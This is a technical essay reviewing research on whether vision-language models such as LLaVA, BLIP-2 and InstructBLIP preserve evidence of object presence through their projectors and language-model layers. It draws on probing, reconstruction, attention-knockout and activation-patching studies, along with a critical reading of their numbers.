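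They then tried to fix both components. They fine-tuned CLIP on captions with inserted or removed objects and, before the usual training, trained the projector to bring images and captions closer together.

| LLaVA-7B | POPE random (%) | POPE popular (%) | POPE adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.42 | 86.63 | 85.13 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 87.80 | 87.30 | 85.87 |
| Projector aligned first | 88.56 | 87.33 | 84.57 |

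The gains on POPE are at most 1.14 points, and the standard error on 3,000 questions is about 0.6. On the existence questions of AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the fine-tuned encoder raised the score from 83 to 93, and the aligned projector raised it to 87. If the encoder were the main cause of errors on POPE, improving it should have helped more there, unless the fine-tuning didn't improve it much. Jing and colleagues suggest that object hallucination may have little to do with alignment.

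### Can a projector with four times as many outputs lose anything?

Because LLaVA's projector turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096, it is tempting to argue that it can't lose anything. But extra room isn't enough on its own, since a function can ignore its input however many numbers it returns. The projector computes

$$f(x) = W_2\, g(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $g$ is the GELU function, $g(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, applied to each number separately. GELU is not monotone. It falls from zero to about −0.17 at $u \approx -0.75$ and then rises, so two inputs can have the same output. For example, −0.25 and −1.5 both give about −0.10. A network with one input and one hidden unit would therefore lose information.

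More hidden units solve the problem. For any number $u$,

$$g(u) - g(-u) = u\,\Phi(u) + u\,\Phi(-u) = u$$

If the first layer stores each input number and its negative in separate hidden units, the second layer can recover the input exactly. This takes 2,048 hidden units, and LLaVA's projector has 4,096. A projector of this shape can therefore preserve its whole input, despite the non-monotone activation.

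The trained projector presumably doesn't use this scheme, but a counting argument suggests that it loses no information either. For two different patch vectors $x$ and $x'$ to produce the same hidden activations, their 2,048 combined entries would have to satisfy 4,096 equations, one per hidden unit. For almost every choice of $W_1$ and $b_1$, the only solution is $x = x'$. The second layer's weight matrix is square, and almost every square matrix is invertible. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so this isn't a proof about LLaVA, but it would be surprising if training had ended on one of the exceptions.

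The argument assumes exact arithmetic, which is a serious limitation. At 16 bits, a number has only about three significant digits, so if the projector shrinks the fork signal to less than a thousandth of the values it is mixed with, rounding erases it. Long before the signal gets that small, a probe with a weight penalty would have trouble reading it, and the language model might too.

It also applies only to projectors like LLaVA's, which process each patch separately and expand it. Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL compress the image:

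| Model | Projector | Numbers in | Numbers out | Out / in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | two-layer MLP on each patch | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 |
| Idefics2 | attention-based resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MLP on groups of four patches | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.70 |

A continuous function with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions must give some different inputs the same output. But real photographs produce only a tiny fraction of the possible encoder outputs, so the compressing projectors may still give different photographs different outputs.

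### Neighbours that change when nothing is lost

*Lost in Embeddings* began by measuring how well all three of these projectors preserve each image's nearest neighbours. Li, Tang and colleagues averaged the image's token vectors before and after the projector, found its $k$ nearest images in each case, and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. An overlap of 1 means that the projector left the set of neighbours unchanged.

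On three sets of images from question-answering benchmarks, the overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a high of 61.6% for LLaVA, but only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. The overlap also depends on the distance measure. In a check with $k = 10$, it was 0.551 with mean-pooled vectors, 0.490 with all the token vectors and 0.377 with normalised ones.

The nearest-neighbour overlap can be low even when the projector loses no information. Suppose three images have the vectors A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). A's nearest neighbour is B. If a projector multiplies the first number by 10, B moves to (10, 0) and C becomes A's nearest neighbour. A's overlap for $k = 1$ is then zero, but dividing the first number by 10 restores the original vectors exactly, and a linear probe could separate the images just as well as before.

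To check whether the reordering did any harm, they measured recall at 5 on photographs of 200 bird species, using both Euclidean distance and inner product. Recall at 5 is conventionally the share of photographs with at least one of the same species among their five nearest neighbours.

| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average neighbour overlap on the birds | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
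| Recall at 5, Euclidean distance, before | 21.82 | 30.81 | 11.74 |
| Recall at 5, Euclidean distance, after | 17.22 | 25.28 | 26.44 |
| Recall at 5, inner product, before | 24.78 | 30.98 | 24.23 |
| Recall at 5, inner product, after | 20.49 | 25.15 | 26.70 |

Qwen2.5-VL's projector changed the neighbours most, but recall with Euclidean distance more than doubled after it. The information about the species must already have been in the encoder's output, in a form that distances between the averaged vectors didn't reflect. In the table, switching from Euclidean distance to the inner product before the projector also doubled recall, to 24.23, and the projector then added only 2.5 points. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore probably due to the distance measure.

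The same reasoning applies to drops in recall. LLaVA's recall dropped by about a fifth with either measure (the paper's text gives 41.4% for Euclidean distance, which doesn't match its table). This shows that distances after the projector are less useful for telling birds apart. A trained probe could weight some directions more than others and might find no drop. The link between overlap and retrieval for individual images was also weak, with rank correlations of about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 for Idefics2.

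### Reconstructing the encoder's output

The second measurement in *Lost in Embeddings* comes closer to testing for lost information. For each model, Li, Tang and colleagues used COCO images to train a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output. If the network succeeds, the projector must have preserved the information, but a failure could mean either that the projector lost it or that the network didn't learn to recover it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations.

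| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction network | 27 million parameters, MLP | 844 million, transformer | 843 million, transformer |
| Error on COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| Error on Flickr30k | 0.097 | 0.854 | 1.069 |

They normalised the vectors first, so if they averaged the error over the numbers in each vector, a network that always predicted the average vector would have an error of about 1. LLaVA's reconstruction would then have recovered about 91% of the variation in the encoder's output. This is a minimum, because a better network might recover more.

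Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.069 on these two datasets and on three others, including photographs taken by blind people and photographs of food. The same error on such different images, no better than predicting the average, suggests that the network failed to train, so the result is weak evidence about the projector. Idefics2's error of about 0.8 is also hard to interpret. When Li, Tang and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA's projector, the error was over four times as high as with the 27-million-parameter MLP, so using transformers on the other two projectors may have made them look worse than they are.

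LLaVA and Idefics2 both wrote worse captions for images with high reconstruction error. LLaVA's captions for the quarter of COCO images with the lowest error scored 86.96 on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, and its captions for the quarter with the highest error scored 73.98. Idefics2 had a larger gap, with scores of 66.13 and 40.84. On questions from blind users, where annotators had marked the part of the image that contains the answer, LLaVA was less accurate when the error in that part was high. In one example, LLaVA misread a number, and patches showing the relevant digit were among the ten worst reconstructed.

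These correlations could mean that the projector loses details the language model needs or, more simply, that small print and cluttered scenes are hard for every component. The correlation between error and caption quality was only −0.077 for LLaVA on COCO, and there was no clear relationship for Qwen2.5-VL.

LLaVA's low average error doesn't rule out the loss of information about small objects. If the projector destroyed the vectors of the six patches that show a distant fork and preserved all the others, the average error would rise by only about 0.01. A more direct test would be to train a fork probe on the encoder's output and then run it, unchanged, on the reconstructed vectors. The reconstruction network isn't trained on fork labels, so it can't memorise them. If the probe scored as well on the reconstructions as on the originals, the projector would have preserved the evidence of forks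 that this probe uses. If it scored worse, a better reconstruction network might still recover that evidence.

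## Q-Former models compared with LLaVA-style models

LLaVA's projector handles each patch separately and returns more numbers than it takes in. A Q-Former combines all the patches and passes on a tenth as many numbers or fewer, so it seems a likely place to lose information about a small object. For the main object of a photograph, Chandhok and colleagues found that linear probes were no less accurate after the Q-Former than before it.

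### Thirty-two learned queries

Li, Li and colleagues designed the Q-Former in BLIP-2 to connect a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model. The Q-Former is a transformer with 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA's projector. Its input is 32 query vectors of 768 numbers each, which are model parameters and so start out the same for every image.

The photograph then changes them step by step. In every block of the Q-Former, the 32 queries exchange information through self-attention. In every other block, they also gather information from the encoder's vectors through cross-attention. For a single attention head, the update to query $z_q$ is

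$$z_q \leftarrow z_q + \sum_i a_{qi}\,V e_i, \qquad a_{qi} = \frac{\exp\left(Qz_q \cdot Ke_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(Qz_q \cdot Ke_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the dot product compares. The weights $a_{qi}$ add up to 1. A query that weights all patches equally therefore does the same as mean pooling, and a six-patch fork survives clearly only if some query puts much of its weight on those six patches. In the first round of cross-attention, the queries don't yet depend on the photograph. In later rounds they do, so they can gather different things from different photographs.

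Each round draws on the encoder's output again, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to the query vectors from one block to the next, and even an unrestricted probe could find more evidence of a fork in a later block than in an earlier one. The inequality does hold between the encoder's complete output and the Q-Former's final output.

After the last block, a linear layer converts each vector from 768 numbers to the width of the language model. This adds no information, so the table gives the output size before that layer. Chandhok and colleagues probed a BLIP-2 model with the larger ViT-g/14 encoder, whose output is 256 × 1,408 according to *Argus* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

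| | Encoder output | Projector output | Out / in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with ViT-L/14 | 257 × 1,024 | 32 × 768 | 0.09 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-g/14 | 256 × 1,408 | 32 × 768 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 |

The Q-Former compresses the image encoder's output by a factor of 11 to 15, but its 24,576 output numbers are still more than enough to encode object presence, which takes at most 80 bits for the 80 COCO classes. Whether the Q-Former retains this information depends on its training.

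Li, Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former in two stages on 129 million images with captions. The first stage has three objectives. One brings the most similar of the 32 outputs close to the caption's vector, and another trains the Q-Former to generate the caption from the information in the queries. The third trains it to distinguish matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones, including some chosen to be hard. A linear classifier scores each of the 32 outputs for this third objective, and the model averages the scores, which is the same as applying the classifier to the mean-pooled output. This trains the Q-Former to make its mean-pooled output easy for a linear probe to read, at least when it has the caption as input. The second stage trains it to help the frozen language model write captions.

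A mean-pooled linear probe should therefore do well on anything that captions usually mention. Captions rarely mention a fork at the edge of a table, and none of these objectives does much to train the queries to preserve information about it.

### A projector that reads the question

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) feeds the user's question into the Q-Former as well as the language model. The question's words join the queries in the self-attention layers, so they can affect what the queries gather from the image. Removing the question from the Q-Former's input lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 63.4% on science questions with images and from 48.4% to 45.9% on GQA, a set of questions about scenes.

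The projector output can therefore vary for the same photograph. LLaVA needs only one run per photograph to probe for all 80 COCO classes, whereas InstructBLIP would need 560,000 Q-Former runs for 7,000 photographs, one for each pair of photograph and class.

In InstructBLIP, the Q-Former already combines the class name with the image, so a single linear probe for all classes would show a misleading jump at the projector rather than at the text tokens. Separate probes for each class therefore matter here too.

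A researcher should also run the fork probe with three different questions, each put to every photograph:

- "Is there a fork in the image?" produces the activations that the language model uses when it answers about forks.
- "Is there a toaster in the image?" shows whether evidence of forks survives when the question is about something else.
- "Describe the image" shows what the Q-Former passes on when no object is named.

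Each question needs its own probe, since Yu and Lee found that a small change in wording between training and testing can lower accuracy. If the fork probe scored 95% with the first question and 75% with the third, the Q-Former would be dropping evidence of forks unless the question asks about them. That might explain an invented fork in a caption, but not a wrong answer to the question about forks.

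The same issue arises in the encoder of some newer models. *iGVLM* (2026) feeds an embedding of the question into every block of a CLIP encoder, so the encoder output also depends on the question.

### Naming the main object

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok and colleagues probed both kinds of model in the same way, with the same mean-pooled linear probes as in their background tests. They used 15 classes from Pascal VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs, with 2,100 images for training and 2,100 for testing. For the last column of the table, they asked the model "What is the central object in the image?", listed the classes, and matched its reply to the closest class name. Guessing would score 6.7%.

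| Accuracy on Pascal VOC (%) | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Probe on language-model output | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.3 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

The table shows no measurable loss at the Q-Former. In BLIP-2, the probe misclassified about 42 test photographs before the Q-Former and about 21 after it. The Q-Former can't have added information, so it must have made the class slightly easier to read from the average. However, scores this close to 100% leave little room to see differences between the projectors, and the results aren't evidence about harder tasks.

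The shuffled-label control covered only LLaVA-NeXT, so there is no such check on the Q-Former probes, though it would probably have added little.

BLIP-2's large drop in accuracy comes later, with a fall of almost 42 points between the projector and the language model's output and another 19 between that output and the model's own answers. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to BLIP-2's lack of instruction tuning (training on questions and instructions paired with good responses), which may have left it unable to follow the question. As evidence, they point to InstructBLIP, the instruction-tuned version, which does much better at both steps.

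Other results also suggest that instruction training matters. Li, Li and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on VQAv2, a general set of questions about images. It scored 52.6% with OPT-6.7B, a language model without instruction training, and 63.0% with FlanT5-XL, which has instruction training but is less than half the size.

However, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP differ in several ways. The BLIP-2 that Chandhok and colleagues tested uses OPT, and their InstructBLIP uses Vicuna. InstructBLIP's Q-Former has also had more training and receives the question. Chandhok and colleagues describe the instruction tuning as covering the full architecture, but Dai and colleagues trained only the Q-Former and kept the language model frozen. Any benefit of the tuning must therefore have come through the Q-Former's 32 output vectors, and the rest of the gain must have come from the change of language model.

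A better comparison would use the BLIP-2 that Dai and colleagues trained with Vicuna-7B, which has the same encoder and language model as InstructBLIP-7B. It scored 38.6% on GQA, against 49.2% for InstructBLIP. Since only the Q-Former differs, this gap comes from the instruction tuning and from giving the Q-Former the question. Probing this version of BLIP-2 would show how much of the drop on Pascal VOC is due to OPT.

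Missing instruction tuning also explains the wrong answers better than it explains the low probe score. A model that doesn't follow the question will answer badly, but the probe only needs the class to be readable from the activations. The amount of training data may affect the probe score. BLIP-2's probe on the language-model output scored 87.0% on PaintSkills, a set of synthetic images, compared with 57.3% on Pascal VOC. The PaintSkills probe had 23,250 training images, 11 times as many as the Pascal VOC probe. Synthetic images are also simpler, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but a learning curve on either would show whether the probe on the language-model output just needs more examples.

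### Birds and dogs

Chandhok and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 bird species and 15 dog breeds, which are much harder to tell apart.

| Accuracy (%) | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Probe on language-model output | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, birds | 92.0 | 93.2 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| InstructBLIP, birds | 92.2 | 94.0 | 60.7 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, birds | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
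| BLIP-2, dogs | 93.6 | 92.0 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| InstructBLIP, dogs | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, dogs | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |

The Q-Formers again lose almost nothing. LLaVA-1.5's projector loses 4.9 points on birds and 3.2 on dogs, even though its output has far more capacity. Some of LLaVA's loss might come from the probe overfitting. The bird probes had only 500 training photographs, and LLaVA's averaged output can vary in up to 4,096 directions, compared with at most 768 for the Q-Former's.

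The results at the language model's output are hard to explain by instruction tuning. InstructBLIP's probe scores 40 points higher than BLIP-2's on birds but 30 points lower on dogs. If instruction tuning made the class readable at this stage, it should have helped with both. Such a large swing suggests that the score depends heavily on details such as pooling or the size of the training set, so a single probe at this stage is weak evidence.

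Chandhok and colleagues offer a different explanation for fine-grained classes. Only 0.17% of the samples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concern dog breeds, so the language model may never have learned to use that information. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) supports this for LLaVA and similar models, finding that their accuracy on a class correlates strongly with how often the class appeared in training, and that with enough data they match dedicated classifiers. Rarity in the training data can't be the main reason for BLIP-2's drop on Pascal VOC, which has common classes such as dogs, cars and chairs.

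### Noisy photographs

In another test, Chandhok and colleagues added noise, blur or snow to the Pascal VOC photographs. The table shows the average accuracy over seven such corruptions, with the change from the clean photographs in brackets.

| Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Probe on language-model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 95.2 (−2.8) | 95.4 (−3.6) | 57.5 (−0.1) |
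| InstructBLIP | 95.3 (−2.7) | 95.9 (−2.7) | 90.5 (−4.5) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.8 (−6.0) | 89.3 (−6.5) | 87.7 (−3.3) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.7 (−7.6) | 88.2 (−8.4) | 87.3 (−6.8) |

Accuracy at the projector falls about half as much in the Q-Former models as in the LLaVA models. Most of this difference is already present at the encoder, although Chandhok and colleagues attribute it to the Q-Former's cross-attention. The projector adds 0.8 points to the drop in BLIP-2 and nothing in InstructBLIP, compared with 0.5 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 in LLaVA-NeXT. The Q-Former models' greater robustness is therefore mostly due to their ViT-g/14 encoder, and a Q-Former attached to LLaVA's encoder might be no more robust than LLaVA's own projector.

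BLIP-2's language-model output hardly changes with the corruption, but this isn't a sign of robustness, because noise can't remove information that never reached this stage. Chandhok and colleagues make this point about the stage in general.

### Small, off-centre and absent objects

Naming the main object in a Pascal VOC photograph is easier than detecting whether a fork is present, as is classifying CIFAR or ImageNet images. The Q-Former's training on captions also favours main objects. The Pascal VOC results therefore don't show whether a Q-Former preserves evidence of a small object, for example whether its output differs between a table with a fork and the same table without one.

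Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Space*, came closer to testing this. They fed an image and a text to the frozen Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and trained a linear probe on all 32 output vectors, concatenated. In the first task, the probe predicted the box around an object that the text described. In the second, it judged whether a statement about how two things were spatially related was true. In the third, it judged whether the text placed an object in the correct cell of a nine-cell grid over the image. They also ran each task with the Q-Former trained along with the probe.

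| Test accuracy (%) | Finding the box | Spatial relation (chance 50) | Right cell (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, frozen Q-Former | 30.3 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| BLIP-2, retrained Q-Former | 71.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| InstructBLIP, frozen Q-Former | 19.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| InstructBLIP, retrained Q-Former | 69.3 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

The retrained versions show that the encoder supplies much of the spatial information and that 32 vectors can hold it. Pantazopoulos and colleagues therefore blame the training objectives rather than the compression. On BLIP-2, probes with two or four layers raised accuracy on spatial relations only from 64.97% to at most 65.15%, so it is unlikely that the linear probe was simply too weak. Overfitting is harder to rule out, since a probe with 24,576 inputs can fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of up to about 49,000 examples.

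Pantazopoulos and colleagues also found that, in the box task, the frozen BLIP-2 Q-Former did better on object categories with larger boxes and worse on those further from the centre. They infer that it summarises the most central things in an image and ignores outliers. If so, it would represent small objects such as forks poorly. However, small boxes are harder to predict accurately even if the Q-Former represents the object well. In addition, these tasks test where an object is, and a model can represent that a fork is present without representing its position.

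### Does the Q-Former lose detail?

*DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim that the Q-Former loses visual information. It used attention weights and gradients to trace which image patches influenced each word of a caption. In one photograph of several remote controls, the queries failed to pick out the purple and red buttons that the caption mentioned, and some queries attended to almost the same region. This method doesn't measure what the query vectors contain, so a probe could still find the buttons in them.

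Their second experiment is more informative, because they kept LLaVA-1.5's encoder, language model and training data and changed only the projector.

| Projector | Image tokens | POPE | Locating objects (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's own | 576 | 86.8 | 46.9 |
| Average pooling of neighbouring patches | 144 | 85.9 | 43.4 |
| Convolutional compressor | 144 | 84.5 | 40.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 79.0 | 15.1 |

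Using a Q-Former lowers the score by 7.8 points on POPE, which tests for object presence directly. It lowers the score on locating objects by two thirds, consistent with the results of Pantazopoulos and colleagues.

However, the POPE drop may come from too little training. This Q-Former had two layers and 558,000 image-text pairs for pre-training, while BLIP-2's learned from 129 million images. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the projector's design may hardly matter when training resources are plentiful. A projector's score can also depend heavily on the rest of the model. In their tests with one encoder and a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, the convolutional compressor scored 52.6 on POPE, against 85.7 for average pooling. With the same encoder and Vicuna-7B, the scores were 86.0 and 87.0.

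The number of tokens doesn't explain the drop either. *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (Li, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared, in a LLaVA-1.5 set-up, projectors that compress the image to very few tokens. TokenPacker, a projector based on cross-attention within regions of the image, had a POPE score of 83.3 with 36 tokens and 80.7 with one. A variant that also receives the question scored 81.3 with one token. Without any image tokens, the score was 45.4. A single token did better than the 144 from the Q-Former in *DeCo*. But that token might mostly describe the scene, and many POPE questions can be answered from the scene alone.

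InstructBLIP's POPE results are consistent with that concern. Its F1 score drops by about 11 points from random to adversarial negatives, compared with 3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The Q-Former may preserve information about the scene better than information about individual objects. But the two models also differ in encoder and training data, and a language model that tends to answer "yes" for plausible objects would produce the same pattern.

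### The missing presence probe

A presence probe on the Q-Former's output could distinguish between these explanations, but none seems to have been published. The presence probes of Li, Zhou and colleagues and the related probe of Tan and colleagues all use LLaVA.

The design would follow the fork probe for LLaVA, with some changes for the Q-Former. Each of the 32 output vectors comes from the same learned query in every photograph, so a researcher can train one small probe per query, with 768 inputs each, and choose the best on validation images. This would find a fork signal that only one query carries, which averaging the vectors might dilute. Testing BLIP-2 first is simpler because its Q-Former does not receive the question. InstructBLIP can follow, with the three questions listed earlier.

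If the encoder probe finds small forks and none of the Q-Former probes do, the researcher can retrain the Q-Former on fork labels, as Pantazopoulos and colleagues did for spatial tasks. A large improvement on new photographs would mean that the 32 vectors can encode the fork but the original training didn't teach the queries to retain it.

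## Following object presence through the language-model layers

Nobody seems to have published a presence probe for a Q-Former, but Li, Zhou and colleagues probed LLaVA-1.5-7B for the presence of a dog at the encoder, the projector and three layers of the language model. The probe's accuracy at the image tokens falls slightly with depth. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses information about the dog, because the text tokens collect information from the image tokens over the same layers.

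### The dog experiment

Li, Zhou and colleagues took 7,000 COCO photographs, half of them with a dog, and used 6,125 for training and 875 for validation. They ran each photograph through the model with the question "Is there a dog in the image?" and stored the activations of the encoder, the projector and layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model. Within the language model, they probed image tokens and text tokens separately. They kept the version of each probe that did best on the validation photographs.

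They tested on the 177 covered dogs to find out whether a probe trained on ordinary photographs could detect that the dog was gone. They scored the model's own answer by comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

The table converts the published percentages into counts and adds 95% confidence intervals.

| | Correct, out of 177 | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-token probe, highest score in the language model | 177 | 100 | 97.9 to 100 |
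| Image-token probe, deepest layer | 168 | 94.92 | 90.6 to 97.3 |
| The model's own answer | 143 | 80.79 | 74.4 to 85.9 |

The deepest image-token probe predicted a dog behind nine of the patches, and the model predicted one behind 34. In the deeper layers, the text-token probes did better than the image-token probes. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention gradually moving visual information into the text tokens.

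On POPEv2, the model correctly said "no" for only 49.0% of the covered objects, far below the interval for the dog photographs. The difference could come from the class, the size of the objects or the choice of photographs. A curve for dogs may look quite different from a curve for forks or chairs.

### What the covered dogs can't show

Testing only on the covered dogs can't reveal a bias toward "absent". The 875 validation photographs could have revealed one, since presumably some contain dogs and others don't. Plotting accuracy on these photographs at each stage would also have been useful, although the researchers had already used them to choose the probes.

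A less obvious problem is that the probes' training images contained no black patches. An invented example shows how this could matter. With a linear probe and mean pooling, a photograph's score is the average of its token scores, and a positive average means "present". Suppose that a background token scores −1, a token showing a dog scores +9, and a black token happens to score −7. The dog and the patch each cover 20% of the image.

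| Photograph | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dog visible | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = +1.0 | present |
| Dog covered by the patch | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−7) = −2.2 | absent |
| Dog visible, patch beside it | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × (−7) = −0.2 | absent |

This probe would score 100% on covered dogs, but it would also miss a dog in full view if a black rectangle covered another part of the photograph. Training on ordinary photographs does not prevent this, because they rarely contain black rectangles, so the probe's response to them is accidental.

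The accident could also produce the opposite result. If black tokens scored +5 at some deeper layer, a covered dog would average 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = +0.2, and the probe would classify the dog as present. The fall from 100% to 94.92% might therefore reflect a change in how the layers represent black patches, with no change in how they represent dogs. Alternatively, the probe at the deepest layer might rely more on context, such as a leash or a park.

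The rise in the text-token curve after the first layer is hard to interpret. Before layer 1, the text tokens are the same for every photograph, so a probe on them must classify all 177 the same way. It would score either 0% or 100%, depending only on its offset.

With probes at only three layers, the image-token accuracy could also have held steady until layer 30 and then dropped.

### How information moves to the text tokens

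Attention is the only operation in the language model that moves information from one token to another. Leaving out normalisation, layer $\ell$ changes the vector of token $i$ by adding two terms:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}$$

The term $a_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention and combines information from the tokens up to $i$. The term $f_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. When the word "dog" in the question attends to the patches that show a dog, evidence of the dog enters the word's vector through $a_i^{(\ell)}$. This step copies the evidence without removing anything from the patches.

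The image tokens can still lose the evidence that an object is present, because every layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to them. These additions affect the answer only if a text token attends to the image tokens in a later layer. Once the evidence has reached the text tokens, training gives the model little reason to keep it readable at the image tokens. Vicuna's earlier training on text also taught its last layers to turn each vector into a prediction of the next word, and this may overwrite some of the visual information.

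An image-token curve can therefore mislead in both directions. The table shows probe accuracy in percent for two invented models on a balanced test set.

| Layer | Model A, image tokens | Model A, final token | Model B, image tokens | Model B, final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 55 | 98 | 55 |
| 12 | 97 | 88 | 98 | 70 |
| 16 | 95 | 96 | 98 | 78 |
| 32 | 85 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Model A's image-token curve falls by 13 points, but nearly all the evidence needed to tell whether the object is present is readable at the final token, which the LM head reads. In Model B, much of that evidence never becomes readable at the final token, even though the image-token curve is flat. A researcher who had only the image-token curves would wrongly conclude that Model A loses more of the evidence.

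The LLaVA-1.5 results resemble those for Model A, with falling accuracy at the image tokens and high accuracy at the text tokens, though the text-token probes used more than the final token.

### Blocking the transfer

A probe can show that the text tokens contain visual information, but not when it arrived or whether the model's answer depends on it. Researchers can test both with attention knockout, which blocks the transfer at chosen layers. Knockout extends the causal mask, which already sets some attention weights to zero. For example, knockout can stop the question's tokens from attending to the image tokens at layers 6 to 14.

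Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this to four models of the LLaVA family and mainly present results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each, and blocked attention in a window of nine layers at a time. They measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer:

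$$\text{change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

where $p_1$ is the probability before blocking and $p_2$ the probability after. A change of −60% would take an answer from a probability of 0.9 to 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the question from attending to the image in one window of layers at a time. The probability of the answer fell most for two groups of windows. Blocking attention in windows centred on layers 0 to 4 lowered it by about 60% on average. Blocking it in windows around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six types of question and by less for the other two. They then blocked the patches containing the objects in the question separately from the other patches. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens first collect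 general information about the whole image and then information about the relevant objects.

In the middle layers, the final token depends on the question's tokens. Blocking its attention to them lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30%, while blocking its direct attention to the image had little effect for most types of question. This suggests that evidence of a dog travels mostly from the image tokens to the question's tokens, then to the final token. If so, a probe on the word "dog" in the question should become accurate a few layers before a probe on the final token.

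Zhang and colleagues also applied the LM head to the final token at every layer. The correct answer in lower case reached a probability of roughly 20% to 70% around the middle layers, depending on the question type, and the capitalised form then became more probable. A researcher who reads "Yes" and "No" scores from intermediate layers should therefore count "yes" and "no" as well, or the answer will seem to emerge at a later layer than it does.

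The layer numbers are approximate. A window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so the second transfer could happen anywhere in that range. Most groups of plain yes-or-no questions are missing because the models did poorly on them. The closest remaining type, with questions such as "Are there either women or men that are running?", was one of the two with a smaller second drop.

### Following presence with edited photographs

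Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested object presence more directly. They used an inpainting model to remove one object from each of a set of COCO photographs, then ran both versions through the vision-language model with a yes-or-no question about the object. They took the output of one attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer) from the run with the object and inserted it at the prompt's tokens in the run without it. If the head carries evidence of the object, the answer should shift toward "yes".

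They measured the shift with perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability of that answer:

$$\text{mediation fraction} = \frac{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}}$$

A value of 1 means this head alone restores the answer, and 0 means it has no effect. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.83 with the object and 0.20 without it, which gives perplexities of about 1.2 and 5. If inserting one head's output lowers the perplexity from 5 to 3.1, the mediation fraction is 0.5, but the probability of "yes" has risen only from 0.20 to 0.32, about a fifth of the way to 0.83. A high mediation fraction can therefore overstate how close the answer came to changing.

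In the LLaVA models, most of the heads with an effect were in layers 11 to 16. In InternVL3.5-8B, a newer model, they were in layers 16 to 22. Few heads in any of these models had a large effect. The analysis used 50 images, so the ranking of individual heads is probably noisy. However, the range of layers agrees with a separate knockout experiment, in which the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. LLaVA's accuracy fell when they did this in the early to middle layers and barely changed when they did it in the later ones.

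They also tested which image tokens carry the evidence into the language model. They replaced the object's tokens, about 8% of the image tokens, with an average image embedding and asked the model to list the objects in the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the object in 58.1% of cases before the change and 19.4% after it. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy only to 56.6%. Most of the evidence is therefore in the object's own tokens, although the remaining correct answers could come from neighbouring tokens or a guess based on the scene.

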